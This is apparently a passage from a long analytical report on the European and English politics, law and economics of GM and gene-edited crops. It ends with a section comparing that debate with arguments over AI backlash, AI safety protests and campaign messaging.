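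WePlanet, a network of environmental groups that supports nuclear power and gene editing, includes activists too young to have joined the campaigns of the 1990s. These activists argued that Greenpeace's position was bad for the environment. In January 2024 WePlanet organised an open letter in which more than 30 Nobel laureates asked the European Parliament to loosen the rules on gene editing. Other laureates had made a similar appeal to Greenpeace in 2016. In February 2024 the Parliament backed a version of the new rules by 307 votes to 263.

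### Whether a conversion story persuades

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, tested whether Lynas's story works better than the same arguments without it. In spring 2017 they showed 727 American adults one of three clips from the Oxford speech:

- **Advocacy.** Lynas lists four benefits of GM crops (90 seconds).
- **Short conversion.** He sets the same four points against what he used to believe (83 seconds).
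- **Long conversion.** He also explains how the comparison with climate science changed his mind (195 seconds).

The viewers then answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would eat it or support a ban on growing it. They also rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of each argument.

A conversion story could plausibly work in two ways. Listeners may trust someone who admits a mistake in public, because doing so is embarrassing. Or the contrast between old and new beliefs may make people look harder at the arguments and find them stronger. The results favoured the second explanation. Viewers of either conversion clip rated the arguments about 0.28 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people who rated the arguments higher also viewed GM food more favourably. Ratings of Lynas's credibility hardly differed. The long clip did no better than the short one, and environmentalists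 did not respond differently from anyone else.

The effect on attitudes was small, though. The direct and indirect effects that Lyons and colleagues report add up to a shift of about 0.08 for the short story and about 0.13 for the long one, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75. With roughly 240 people per clip, chance could produce differences of that size. The researchers also asked about attitudes before they asked about the arguments, so some people may have praised the arguments because they already liked GM food.

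The effect may be larger than the experiment found, because over half of those who saw the plain advocacy clip also thought Lynas had changed his mind, and few viewers felt strongly about the subject in the first place. Everyone watched Lynas argue for GM crops, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the clips was better than no clip.

### The court ruling of 2018

The EU wrote its GM laws before Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, the main tool for gene editing, in 2012. CRISPR cuts a plant's DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often makes a small change when it repairs the cut. Doudna has compared CRISPR to a surgeon's scalpel, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, while others have likened older genetic modification to a blacksmith's hammer.

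Breeders had long used a much cruder way to change a plant's own DNA. They exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which caused random mutations, and kept any plants that proved useful. The 2001 directive exempted this method, known as mutagenesis, from its approval rules. Supporters argued that gene editing should get the same exemption because it also produces mutations.

The Confédération Paysanne, the small farmers' union that had opposed GM crops in the 1990s, went to court with other French groups to prevent this. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record, so gene-edited plants were regulated as GMOs. A breeder needed GM approval to sell a plant with one known change, but not to sell one with many unknown mutations from radiation. However, the judges were interpreting a law about techniques, and CRISPR was a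 new technique.

In April 2021 the Commission published a study in response to the ruling. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that in this study the Commission acknowledged that treating similar plants with similar risks differently may not be justified. In 2023 the Commission proposed a new law.

### The regulation of June 2026

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 4 December 2025, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. The Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. The European Commission says the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but its main rules apply only from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then.

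The law covers "new genomic techniques" (NGTs), which means gene editing and the transfer of genes between plants that could cross with each other anyway. It sorts plants made with these techniques into two categories. The table draws on the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | A limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
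| Before sale | The developer submits evidence that the plant qualifies | Full risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | On seed only, plus a public database | On seed and food, with records along the supply chain |
| National bans on growing | No opt-out | Governments may opt out |
| Organic farming | Not allowed, but unavoidable traces do not break the rules | Not allowed |

A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the genetic change. Europeans fought over those two traits in the 1990s. A breeder could use CRISPR to make one wheat that survives drought and another that survives a weedkiller, and only the first could avoid the full GM rules. European law therefore now depends partly on a plant's traits, although the technique used to make the plant still determines whether the law applies.

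Many of the remaining objections concern ownership. European breeders have traditionally been free to develop new varieties from each other's, and a patent on a trait can stop them. ARCHE NOAH, an Austrian seed-saving group quoted in GMWatch's *Review 606*, warned that the law "opens the floodgates to a wave of patents". The law rules out patents on traits that occur in nature and lets farmers save seed, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). It also makes developers of category 1 plants declare their patents, and sets up a code of conduct on fair licensing. But the code is voluntary, so small breeders still have reason to worry.

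The Slovak government and a group of German organic plant breeders have each asked the EU's courts to rule on the regulation (GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*).

### England's law and the High Court

England changed its rules sooner, with the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023. The Act created a category of "precision bred" plants and animals, whose genetic changes could all have come from traditional breeding, and took them out of GM law. Regulations in 2025 put this into practice for plants. A developer needs official confirmation that a plant qualifies, and a separate authorisation to sell food made from it. Confirmations and authorisations appear on public registers, but the food needs no special label. The English definition does not mention particular traits, so a herbicide-tolerant plant could qualify. Scotland, Wales and Northern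 Ireland kept the old rules.

The campaign group Beyond GM, a food journalist and two organic farmers challenged the regulations. One of the farmers was Patrick Holden, who had led the Soil Association during the campaigns of the 1990s. On 4 June 2026 the High Court ruled in their favour in *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (Johnson, 2026). It found that officials had wrongly told the farming minister that the Act gave him no power to require labels on food. His decision was legally "irrational" because he might well have looked into other options had he known he had this power.

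Johnson did not find that precision-bred plants were dangerous. He rejected the arguments that the regulations violated the farmers' human rights and that the government should have assessed their effect on protected habitats. But he accepted that organic farmers would find it significantly harder to keep their certification, and called the minister's recorded discussion of labels "somewhat perfunctory". He also thought the government had a logical reason to hurry, since it wanted to attract investment before the EU changed its own rules.

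The judge left open what should happen to the regulations. On 23 June a new farming minister, Stephen Morgan, decided to keep the policy after 11 days in the job and a meeting of about 15 minutes, according to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid*. Two days later the government cited this decision in arguing against quashing the regulations. Beyond GM then brought a second legal challenge, arguing that officials had rushed Morgan with an inadequate briefing. The government says it told him to accept the judgment and reconsider with an open mind. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported in October that the court would return to the first case in November.

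A trade agreement with the EU may matter more than either case. It leaves England's rules in place until 2028, but their future after that is uncertain (Morrison 2026, *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*). England's head start may last only about three years.

### Whether Europeans stopped worrying

Eurobarometer changed its question about food worries between 2010 and 2019, so the two figures people often cite to show that Europeans have relaxed about GM food aren't directly comparable. In 2010, interviewers asked people how worried they were about each item on a list, and 66% said they worried about GM food. In 2019, interviewers asked people to choose the topics that concerned them most, and only 27% chose GM food. Someone who worried about GM food but worried more about pesticides could have counted in 2010 and not in 2019.

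The two surveys do suggest that GM food became a lower priority. In 2010 it was among the most common worries, and in 2019 it ranked well below pesticide residues. The evidence for a longer fall in reluctance, since 1999, has a similar weakness. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*, which reports that fall, acknowledges that differences in terminology between studies made comparisons difficult. Concern has probably fallen, but these figures cannot show by how much.

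### What changed the law

There is little sign that the converts directly changed government policy. Speaking before Lynas at the same Oxford conference, Britain's environment secretary, Owen Paterson, had already called for the government to promote GM crops, Research Professional News' *Environmentalist Mark Lynas urges critics to recognise that GM does not harm* reported. Two years after Lynas's speech, most EU governments opted out of growing GM crops. The 2026 regulation keeps the old rules for Bt maize and the other crops that Lynas had apologised for opposing. If the converts had won the argument, governments should have loosened those rules too.

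Gene editing made a compromise possible, because politicians could support it without defending the GM crops their voters had rejected. The French campaigners then won the 2018 ruling, which forced the EU to choose between applying its full GM rules to gene-edited plants and writing new rules for them.

Politicians also had economic reasons. England's government openly wanted to get ahead of the EU. A supporter of the European law, quoted in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, said the Parliament had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security". Public statements like these are weak evidence of what persuaded anyone. Italy's parliament provided stronger evidence in 2023, when it allowed outdoor tests of gene-edited plants by adding a provision to an emergency law on drought.

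GMWatch instead links the industry's recent success to Brexit and the rise of the far right. Brexit mattered in England, which could not have passed its law as an EU member. The far right is a less convincing explanation. The European Parliament records that Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's nationalist party, formally objected to the EU proposal.

The best argument that the converts had influence is the vote of February 2024, when the proposal would have failed if 23 members had switched sides. Lynas and WePlanet may have made it easier for some members to support gene editing and still call themselves environmentalists. But nobody seems to have tested this, and the farm lobby was also asking members to support gene editing.

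## What the restrictions cost and what they achieved

WePlanet's activists said that Greenpeace was harming the environment by opposing GM crops. Economists measure this kind of harm as a forgone benefit, the gain a technology would have brought if nobody had blocked or delayed it. Their estimates run from about $2 million for a year's delay in Benin to €335 billion a year for the EU. Much of that range comes from differences in what they count and what they assume would have happened without the restrictions.

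### How the estimates work

An economist first imagines a history in which farmers could plant the crop from a certain year, then estimates how many would have done so and what each hectare would have gained. The foregone benefit is the sum over all the years of

*A* × (*p* − *q*) × *b*,

where *A* is the area of the crop, *p* the share farmers would have planted with GM seed, *q* the share they did plant and *b* the gain per hectare. Most economists also discount later years, because people value money now more than money later.

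Suppose a country has a million hectares of maize, and an insect-resistant variety would earn farmers an extra $50 a hectare. After approval, the share planted with it rises by two percentage points a year and reaches 40% in year 20. Farmers gain $1 million in the first year and $20 million in the last, for a total of $210 million. If the government approves the variety ten years late, they gain only $55 million by year 20 and so forgo $155 million. A one-year delay would cost them $20 million. The table shows the ten-year loss under other assumptions, without discounting.

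| Adoption and gain per hectare | Approved at once | Approved ten years late | Foregone benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% after 20 years, $50 | $210m | $55m | $155m |
| 40% after 10 years, $50 | $310m | $110m | $200m |
| 80% after 20 years, $50 | $420m | $110m | $310m |
| 40% after 20 years, $10 | $42m | $11m | $31m |

The delay is the same in every row, but the estimate varies tenfold. Nobody can observe the adoption rate or the gain per hectare for a crop that the country's farmers have never grown.

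### Delayed crops in Africa

*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to insect-resistant maize in Kenya, disease-resistant cooking bananas in Uganda, and insect-resistant cowpeas in Benin, Niger and Nigeria. It assumed that adoption would reach 40% after 20 years, and estimated that a one-year delay cost between $2 million in Benin and $97 million in Uganda, and a ten-year delay between $17 million and $819 million.

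Those totals include the value of reducing stunting, the failure of badly nourished children to grow properly. For Kenya, stunting accounted for $31 million of the cost of a one-year delay by one method and $3 million by another. The estimates of lives saved are just as uncertain. Wesseler and colleagues calculated that Kenya could in theory have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting the maize in 2006, and Uganda between 500 and 5,500 by adopting the banana in 2007.

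The Ugandan figure is hard to accept because field trials of the banana began only in 2007. Wesseler and colleagues asked several experts about the banana's status but could not establish it. Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate for Golden Rice had the same weakness, because it also assumed that the crop was ready.

Delays can also come from sources other than regulators. *Opportunities for Orphan Crops* reports a simulation for virus-resistant cassava in Uganda, in which a five-year delay in research or approval cut the rate of return from 98% to 36%. A five-year delay in adoption, for example because seed was scarce, cut it to 46%.

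### Yields, pesticides and farm income

Estimates for crops that farmers already grow have a firmer basis. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of GM soya, maize and cotton. The table gives the average difference from non-GM crops.

| | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
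| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | +2% |
| Cost of pesticide | −39% | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer's profit | +68% | +69% | +64% |

The profit figures account for the higher price of GM seed. For herbicide-tolerant crops, the changes in profit and pesticide quantity could both be due to chance. Farmers who grew them spent less on weedkiller without using less of it, because glyphosate was cheap.

The 22% figure is still widely used, for example in *The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments*, a review from August 2026. But it averages study results without weighting them by the area planted with each crop. Insect-resistant crops supplied 353 of the 451 yield results, while soya, which is mostly herbicide-tolerant, covers about half the world's GM area. Yield gains were also 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones. Applying the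 22% to European farms would therefore be a mistake.

Klümper and Qaim found that industry-funded studies did not report significantly higher yields, though the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way. A more serious problem is that farmers who choose GM seed may have bigger farms, more education or better irrigation, which could raise their yields whatever seed they used. *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Science*, describes a randomised trial in Bangladesh that avoids this problem. In that trial, Bt eggplant raised yields by 50% and cut pesticide costs by 40%.

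In *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, Brookes (2026) estimates that GM crops reduced global pesticide use by 6.5% by weight, with nearly half of the reduction coming from insect-resistant cotton. This is far below the meta-analysis's 37%, partly because the global figure includes the huge area of herbicide-tolerant crops. In a companion paper, Brookes, who works for a consultancy, estimates that GM crops raised farm incomes by $384.9 billion over the same period, or $106 per hectare, with slightly more than half going to developing countries.

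### What national bans cost

The most careful estimate of the crop yields lost to bans comes from Hansen and Wingender (2023), *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, which covers 60 crops in 120 countries between 1986 and 2019. For maize, they compared yields with those of crops that have no GM version, such as wheat, in the same country. They then checked whether the gap widened more after the country approved GM maize than it did in countries without GM maize. These comparisons are meant to separate the effect of GM maize from general improvements in a country's farming and worldwide improvements in maize.

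They found large gains in poor, warm countries, where pests and weeds do the most damage. In a country like India, GM maize would raise national yields by 64% after ten years. In countries as rich and cool as the United States, only cotton yields rose. American farmers still grow the other GM crops because those crops make weeds and pests cheaper to control.

Hansen and Wingender calculate that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019, and that lifting every ban ten years earlier would have added another $69 billion. Bans therefore limited the gain to about a third of what it could have been, and sub-Saharan Africa lost the most. Without GM crops, the world would have needed 48 million more hectares of cropland, about the area of Spain, to produce the same amount.

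The $69 billion figure is probably too high as a measure of what people lost. It values the extra harvest at existing prices, but a bigger harvest would lower them. Noack and colleagues add that lower prices may have led farmers in countries without GM crops to invest less, which would make the effect of GM crops on yields look larger than it was. But the figure also leaves out savings on weeding and spraying, which are the main gain in rich countries.

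Economy-wide models try to account for price changes, but their results differ greatly. Noack and colleagues cite an estimate that GM crops cut crop prices by 10% to 20%. Barbosa, Han and colleagues (2025) report preliminary results in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* that suggest a cut of only 1.3%, and a 0.3% rise in consumption of farm produce. They have not yet modelled the bans, and they leave out animal feed. In a Purdue University model described by ChemistryViews, food costs 0.27% to 2.2% more in a world without GM maize, soya and cotton, and poorer countries are hit hardest.

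The largest estimate comes from Alliance for Science (2023), which campaigns for biotechnology. It put the cost to the EU of not adopting gene editing at €171 billion to €335 billion a year. Even the lower figure is more than twice Hansen and Wingender's estimate for all the world's bans on GM crops. But the total includes medicine, materials, chemicals and energy, and depends on forecasts up to 2040, so it is of little use for judging the cost of restricting crops.

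### Emissions from European farming

Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated in 2022 that growing GM crops in the EU would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5% of EU farming emissions. They explain the method in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*. They assumed that European farmers would adopt five GM crops as widely as American farmers had, and that yields would rise by 9.7% with insect resistance and 6.5% with herbicide tolerance. Each extra tonne grown in Europe would replace a tonne grown elsewhere, so farmers abroad would clear less land.

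They acknowledge that assuming one-for-one replacement probably exaggerates the benefit, but they think that leaving out other countries that might have followed Europe's example more than offsets this. Neither effect is easy to measure.

The yield assumption is a bigger problem. Maize and oilseed rape account for 30 of the 33 million tonnes, and Hansen and Wingender found no yield gain from genetically modified versions of either crop in countries like the United States. If that also holds for Europe, most of the saving disappears. Many European maize farmers also have little trouble with the corn borer, so they would have less reason than Americans to buy insect-resistant seed.

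### Environmental harm that Europe may have avoided

Noack and colleagues found that the environmental effects of GM crops depended on the engineered trait. By one estimate, reduced pesticide spraying on Bt cotton prevented millions of poisonings a year among Indian smallholders, though resistant pests may reduce this benefit. In the United States, birds that eat insects benefited from GM crops, while birds that eat plants declined, especially where farmers grew GM soya.

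Herbicide-tolerant crops have a worse record. To control weeds that had become resistant to glyphosate, companies introduced crops that tolerate a second weedkiller, dicamba, which can drift and damage neighbours' fields. In Brazil, deforestation increased in the areas where GM crops raised productivity most. Higher yields may have saved forest elsewhere by lowering prices, but Noack and colleagues say nobody has tested this with global data.

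Newer studies also found evidence that the spraying harmed health. Dias, Rocha and Soares's *Down the River* used the spread of GM soya in Brazil to study people exposed to glyphosate through water, far from where farmers had sprayed it. It found more infant deaths, premature births and underweight babies. Reynier and Rubin's *Glyphosate exposure and GM seed rollout unequally reduced perinatal health* (2025) found that glyphosate exposure in the rural United States cut average birthweight by about an ounce and shortened pregnancy by a day, according to Public Health Watch's *Herbicide linked to poorer newborn health* (2025). Rubin told OPB (2025) that any other cause would have to have affected the same counties just as GM seed arrived. He acknowledged that the study was not a randomised trial.

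These studies are the best environmental argument for Europe's restrictions, though they apply to herbicide-tolerant crops, not Bt crops. Europe probably avoided some extra spraying and some resistant weeds by keeping herbicide-tolerant crops out of its fields. But it still imports soya from Brazil and Argentina to feed its livestock, so part of the harm occurs there instead.

### Labels, choice and markets

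Other gains do not depend on whether the crops cause harm. In *The possible deregulation of certain GMOs in the EU*, a report for the Green group in the European Parliament, Ely, van Zwanenberg and colleagues (2023) say that EU labelling and traceability rules support consumers' right to choose. They also argue that the spread of GM crops would leave organic farmers with fewer suitable seeds and the cost of keeping harvests separate.

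Once supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, people who would have bought cheaper GM food lost that choice. Organic and non-GM farmers gained a protected market. That market also put pressure on other countries. Hansen and Wingender report that Mexico allowed GM soya in 2012 but quickly withdrew permission because honey producers feared losing sales to Europe.

Campaigners also won the public more say, in both the Philippines and Europe. This is hard to value in money, and most of the economic estimates leave it out. In *Public Concerns, Farm Level Performance and the GM Crop Debate*, an article in Choices, agricultural economists accept that evidence about farm productivity cannot by itself answer people's concerns about risk and trust.

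### Whether strict rules helped the big companies

Many campaigners opposed GM crops because they distrusted companies such as Monsanto. Their critics say the expensive rules they demanded kept out everyone except those companies. Noack and colleagues cite an estimate that regulation costs a developer more than $40 million for each new trait, more than most public institutes and small companies can afford. By 2020, four companies controlled over half of the world's seed market.

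*Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) compared the cost of developing a gene-edited plant under GM rules and under the rules for conventional varieties. In one of its three cases, approval took five years and cost $9 million under GM rules, compared with one year and $2 million under conventional rules. Across the three cases, GM rules raised development costs by 63% to 76%. Because they also delayed sales, a plant had to earn about two and a half times as much each year to break even.

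Ely and colleagues instead blame patents for the concentration of the seed market. They argue that companies would not have invested in GM crops without patents, which then allowed a few companies to dominate. The industry became concentrated even in the United States, where campaigners mostly lost, which supports their argument. But American approval was also expensive and slow. Beghin and colleagues cite a study which found that applications after 1997 spent 1,146 days longer with regulators than earlier ones.

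Both explanations are probably right. Patents helped large companies dominate, and approval costs made it harder for anyone to challenge them. The EU's new rules for gene-edited plants will partly test this from 2028, because plants with simpler edits will skip the full approval process but can still be patented. If small breeders still don't develop them, approval costs were not the main obstacle.

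### Who caused the costs

Hansen and Wingender's $69 billion is the cost of the bans, not of the campaigns. Estimating the campaigners' share would require a second counterfactual, with the same BSE crisis, cautious governments and nervous supermarkets, but in which Greenpeace had not campaigned. Nobody seems to have constructed one.

Hansen and Wingender say that campaign groups, notably British ones, orchestrated the opposition, but they attribute much of its success to slow approval procedures. In the Andes, for example, Bolivia and Colombia let companies run risk assessments and field trials at the same time, and approved GM crops before the opposition arrived from Europe. Peru required companies to do them one after the other, and by the time a company was ready to sell, the opposition was too strong.

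Governments also made choices that campaigners did not force on them. China banned growing GM soya while importing about a third of the world's soya crop. In its 2000 guidance, the European Commission told officials to weigh the consequences of inaction, but Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that in practice the EU ignored forgone benefits. By 2006, Romanian farmers had planted herbicide-tolerant soya on 80% of their soya land. EU law, which campaigners had helped to shape, required them to stop when Romania joined the EU in 2007.

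Opponents of GM food slightly outnumbered its supporters in the 1999 Eurobarometer, so Masip understates the opposition in *Don't Fear GM Crops, Europe!* by blaming politicians who were afraid of a "small but vocal minority". Companies share the responsibility. They put most of their effort into two traits that shoppers had no reason to want, and they held back GM wheat and rice partly because they expected consumers to object.

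### The credibility of environmental groups

The dispute clearly damaged Greenpeace's reputation with some scientists, including the Nobel laureates who signed the 2016 open letter. But the laureates chose to speak out, so their letter does not show what scientists in general thought of Greenpeace before or after.

No survey seems to have measured whether the wider public came to trust environmental groups less because of their campaigns against GM crops. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or test whether learning about a group's position on GM food makes people doubt what it says about the climate.

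The indirect evidence suggests any loss was small. People still ranked campaign groups above industry as a source of information about GM food. Campaigners and their allies won important court cases in 2018, 2024 and 2026, so they kept much of their influence. GM food has also slipped down the list of Europeans' worries, which makes it less likely that many people judge Greenpeace by it.

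## The GMO comparison in arguments about AI

The first people to compare AI with GM food wanted more AI and feared that the public would turn against it. University College London, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Conservative peer Baroness Harding warned of this possibility in written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in 2017. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took the warning seriously in its report *AI in the UK* (2018). In its view, companies and researchers had "struggled to articulate" how GM crops would help consumers, and people concluded that big corporations would gain most. The committee thought the same could happen with AI, because consumers would not see many of its benefits directly. It told businesses to pass these benefits on as better and cheaper services.

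Jim Al-Khalili, a physicist and president of the British Science Association, predicted a similar backlash that September (Laursen, *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash*, 2018). He worried that public services would then fail to make full use of AI and that inequality would grow. Lord Holmes said in a debate that AI was "likely to be the latest GM" unless the public felt part of it (Hansard, *Monday 19th November 2018*, 2018).

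These warnings blamed opposition mainly on a failure to explain the benefits. The historian David Edgerton disagreed, and told the committee that governments should give people choices instead of trying to make them "embrace changes that are dictated from above". The committee's theory has also been a poor predictor of public opinion. Chatbots gave people AI they could use directly, yet Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported in 2026 on a poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

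### Etzioni's prediction about AI-written text

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded a group to fight political deepfakes, uses the comparison to predict that a backlash will fade. He was writing for GeekWire in 2026, after Wikipedia's volunteer editors had banned articles written by large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He expects opposition to AI-written text to go the way of opposition to GM food, for three reasons:

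- Many readers cannot tell competent AI prose from human prose, just as nobody can tell whether the corn syrup in a fizzy drink came from GM maize.
- AI text costs almost nothing to produce, so publishers will use it, as farmers used seed that saved them money.
- Voluntary labels will satisfy the minority who care. The Non-GMO Project already verifies more than 50,000 food products.

This is a fair description of the United States, but not of Europe, where farmers still grow hardly any GM crops. Europeans could not taste the difference either, so EU law made suppliers keep records. A government that wanted to identify AI text could try the same. Etzioni also says that European concern about GM food fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, but Eurobarometer changed its question between those surveys.

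The worst outcome Etzioni considers is a flood of AI writing that crowds out human writing and spoils the data used to train later models. He does not discuss whether people could lose control of a much more capable system, so his argument gives no reason to think this fear will fade or is mistaken.

### The GM protests as a model for pausing AI

Some campaigners see the GM protests as an example to follow. Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, asked in *Go Mobilize?* whether protests could get the United States to pause AI development on its own within about five years. Harrison posted it in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The research involved 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops, a survey of six expert historians, and ten hours on social movements. Harrison was less confident about the lessons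 for AI than about the history.

The study found that "trigger events" were crucial in turning Europeans against GM food. Two of its three examples, BSE and the news in February 1997 that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, were unrelated to the safety of GM food. The campaigners also had political allies, since Green parties and other sympathisers held office in several countries. They did not need large crowds. Harrison found no anti-GM demonstration of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s, but a few activists dressed as superheroes made the news by occupying Monsanto's offices. Similarly, the BBC and *Time* covered a small protest in May 2023 against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

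Harrison concluded that a pause was possible but would be hard to win soon, mainly because no party in power supported one. Harrison also doubted that sabotage would work. A companion piece, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), estimates that protests raised the probability of Europe's de facto moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. The estimate is plausible but little more than an informed guess, because Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case in that piece.

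Several of the study's premises about AI politics are out of date. In 2023 Harrison knew of no policymaker who supported a pause. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and by September there were calls for regulation from both parties, according to Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026). Regulation is a much smaller demand than a pause, but campaigners are less isolated than they were.

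The AI industry is also better organised. Harrison thought AI companies were probably lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies had, and put biotechnology lobbying in America at over $140 million between 1998 and 2003. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million by itself. That money is for elections, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but this reason for optimism has largely gone.

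Public feeling may also have changed. In June 2025 a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it" and that AI had not yet had its trigger event. The poll that compared AI with ICE suggests the infatuation has worn off, at least in the United States. The protests are still small. A rally in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

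### Whether to argue from injustice or from evidence

Harrison's most debatable advice is that protesters should stress injustice rather than the probability of extinction. The study argues that slogans about a 10% chance of extinction do not mobilise people, because abstract arguments about the future make nobody angry. The injustice, on this account, is that a handful of company heads are deciding for all of humanity to keep building AI that they admit might kill everyone. In a later comment, Harrison gave the lack of democratic input as an example of this injustice.

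A campaign that took this advice would not be anti-science just for talking about injustice, because whether a company may impose a risk on people who never agreed to it is a question of values. But the complaint also depends on a factual claim, since building AI without asking people is a much smaller injustice if the danger is negligible. Campaigners can start with consent, but when asked how likely the harm is, they need an answer they are willing to revise. They would be anti-science if they kept repeating factual claims after good evidence had refuted them, as some opponents of Golden Rice did.

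Another danger is that campaigners will hide their real reasons. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online, makes this complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He describes a large British study that tested which messages alarm people about AI. Warnings of extinction mostly failed, messages about warfare and the environment worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that look for whatever message will turn the public against AI.

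European governments often presented their economic and political objections to GM crops as safety concerns. AI safety campaigners are tempted to do the opposite, because their main concern is safety but they are being advised to talk about something else. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns about extinction, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". If a campaigner who mainly fears extinction tells a town that a new data centre will pollute its water, and the company then proves that it won't, the campaigner will still oppose the data centre and the town will have good reason to feel misled.

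Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, has a reasonable answer. He thinks job losses, surveillance and the danger of extinction all arise because a few investors and executives have too much power and nobody restrains them. Someone who believes that can talk about jobs without hiding anything. Campaigners can also work openly with people who have other worries, as Greenpeace did with consumer groups over labelling.

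The GM case supports Harrison's advice less than the study suggests. The European focus groups and the British survey of 2003 both found widespread doubts about the long-term effects of GM food, whereas Harrison thinks its opponents were mainly concerned with whether it was morally acceptable. Arguments about risk seem to have influenced people, especially those who already distrusted the institutions in charge.

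### Accusations of panic

Ng compares fear of AI with fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged for years. He says holding back nuclear energy led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. Like the economists' estimates for GM crops, his argument is about forgone benefits, and it is a good reason to count the harm from delay. But it assumes that the fear of AI is overblown, which is the point in dispute. Protesters' mistakes about nuclear power or GM food are only weak evidence that other protesters are wrong about AI.

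Ng also accuses big AI companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to block open-source competitors. Expensive approval rules helped keep small developers out of the GM seed market, so the risk that AI rules could do the same deserves attention even if the companies' fears are sincere.

President Donald Trump made a much cruder accusation in September 2026, when he posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he also likened these fears to warnings about climate change, which he has dismissed despite the scientific evidence. His support is therefore awkward for anyone who wants to call the campaigners anti-science. Mark Lynas wanted people to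 trust scientists on both crops and the climate, but Trump is inviting them to ignore expert warnings about both the climate and AI.

The Genetic Literacy Project, a pro-biotechnology site, has also applied the language of panic to AI. In *AI doomsday projections* it republished part of an article that says most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". Surveys of AI researchers are a better test of what most experts think. A researcher could also reject claims of "imminent" danger from today's systems and still worry about later ones.

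### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, takes the risks of AI seriously but thinks a popular campaign would make them harder to deal with. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that useful policies change as the technology does. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Movements find it hard to change their demands because supporters see this as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can count deaths to see whether a policy works, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes to take over the movement.

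Leicht also thinks a movement would damage the genuine public support that AI safety already has and the credibility of its experts. In 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because politicians believed the opposition to the ban was spontaneous. If donors pay to build a movement, opponents can dismiss all public concern as manufactured. Experts would also get the blame for whatever the protesters did. Leicht would prefer narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or young people.

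The GM campaigns support some of this. Some opponents of Golden Rice kept using an argument about its first version long after breeders had improved it, which is the inflexibility that Leicht fears. Greenpeace also lost the respect of many Nobel laureates because of its position. The European coalition's demand for labelling, however, suited groups with very different aims and stayed useful for years.

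Events in 2026 supported his point about blame. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, but an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

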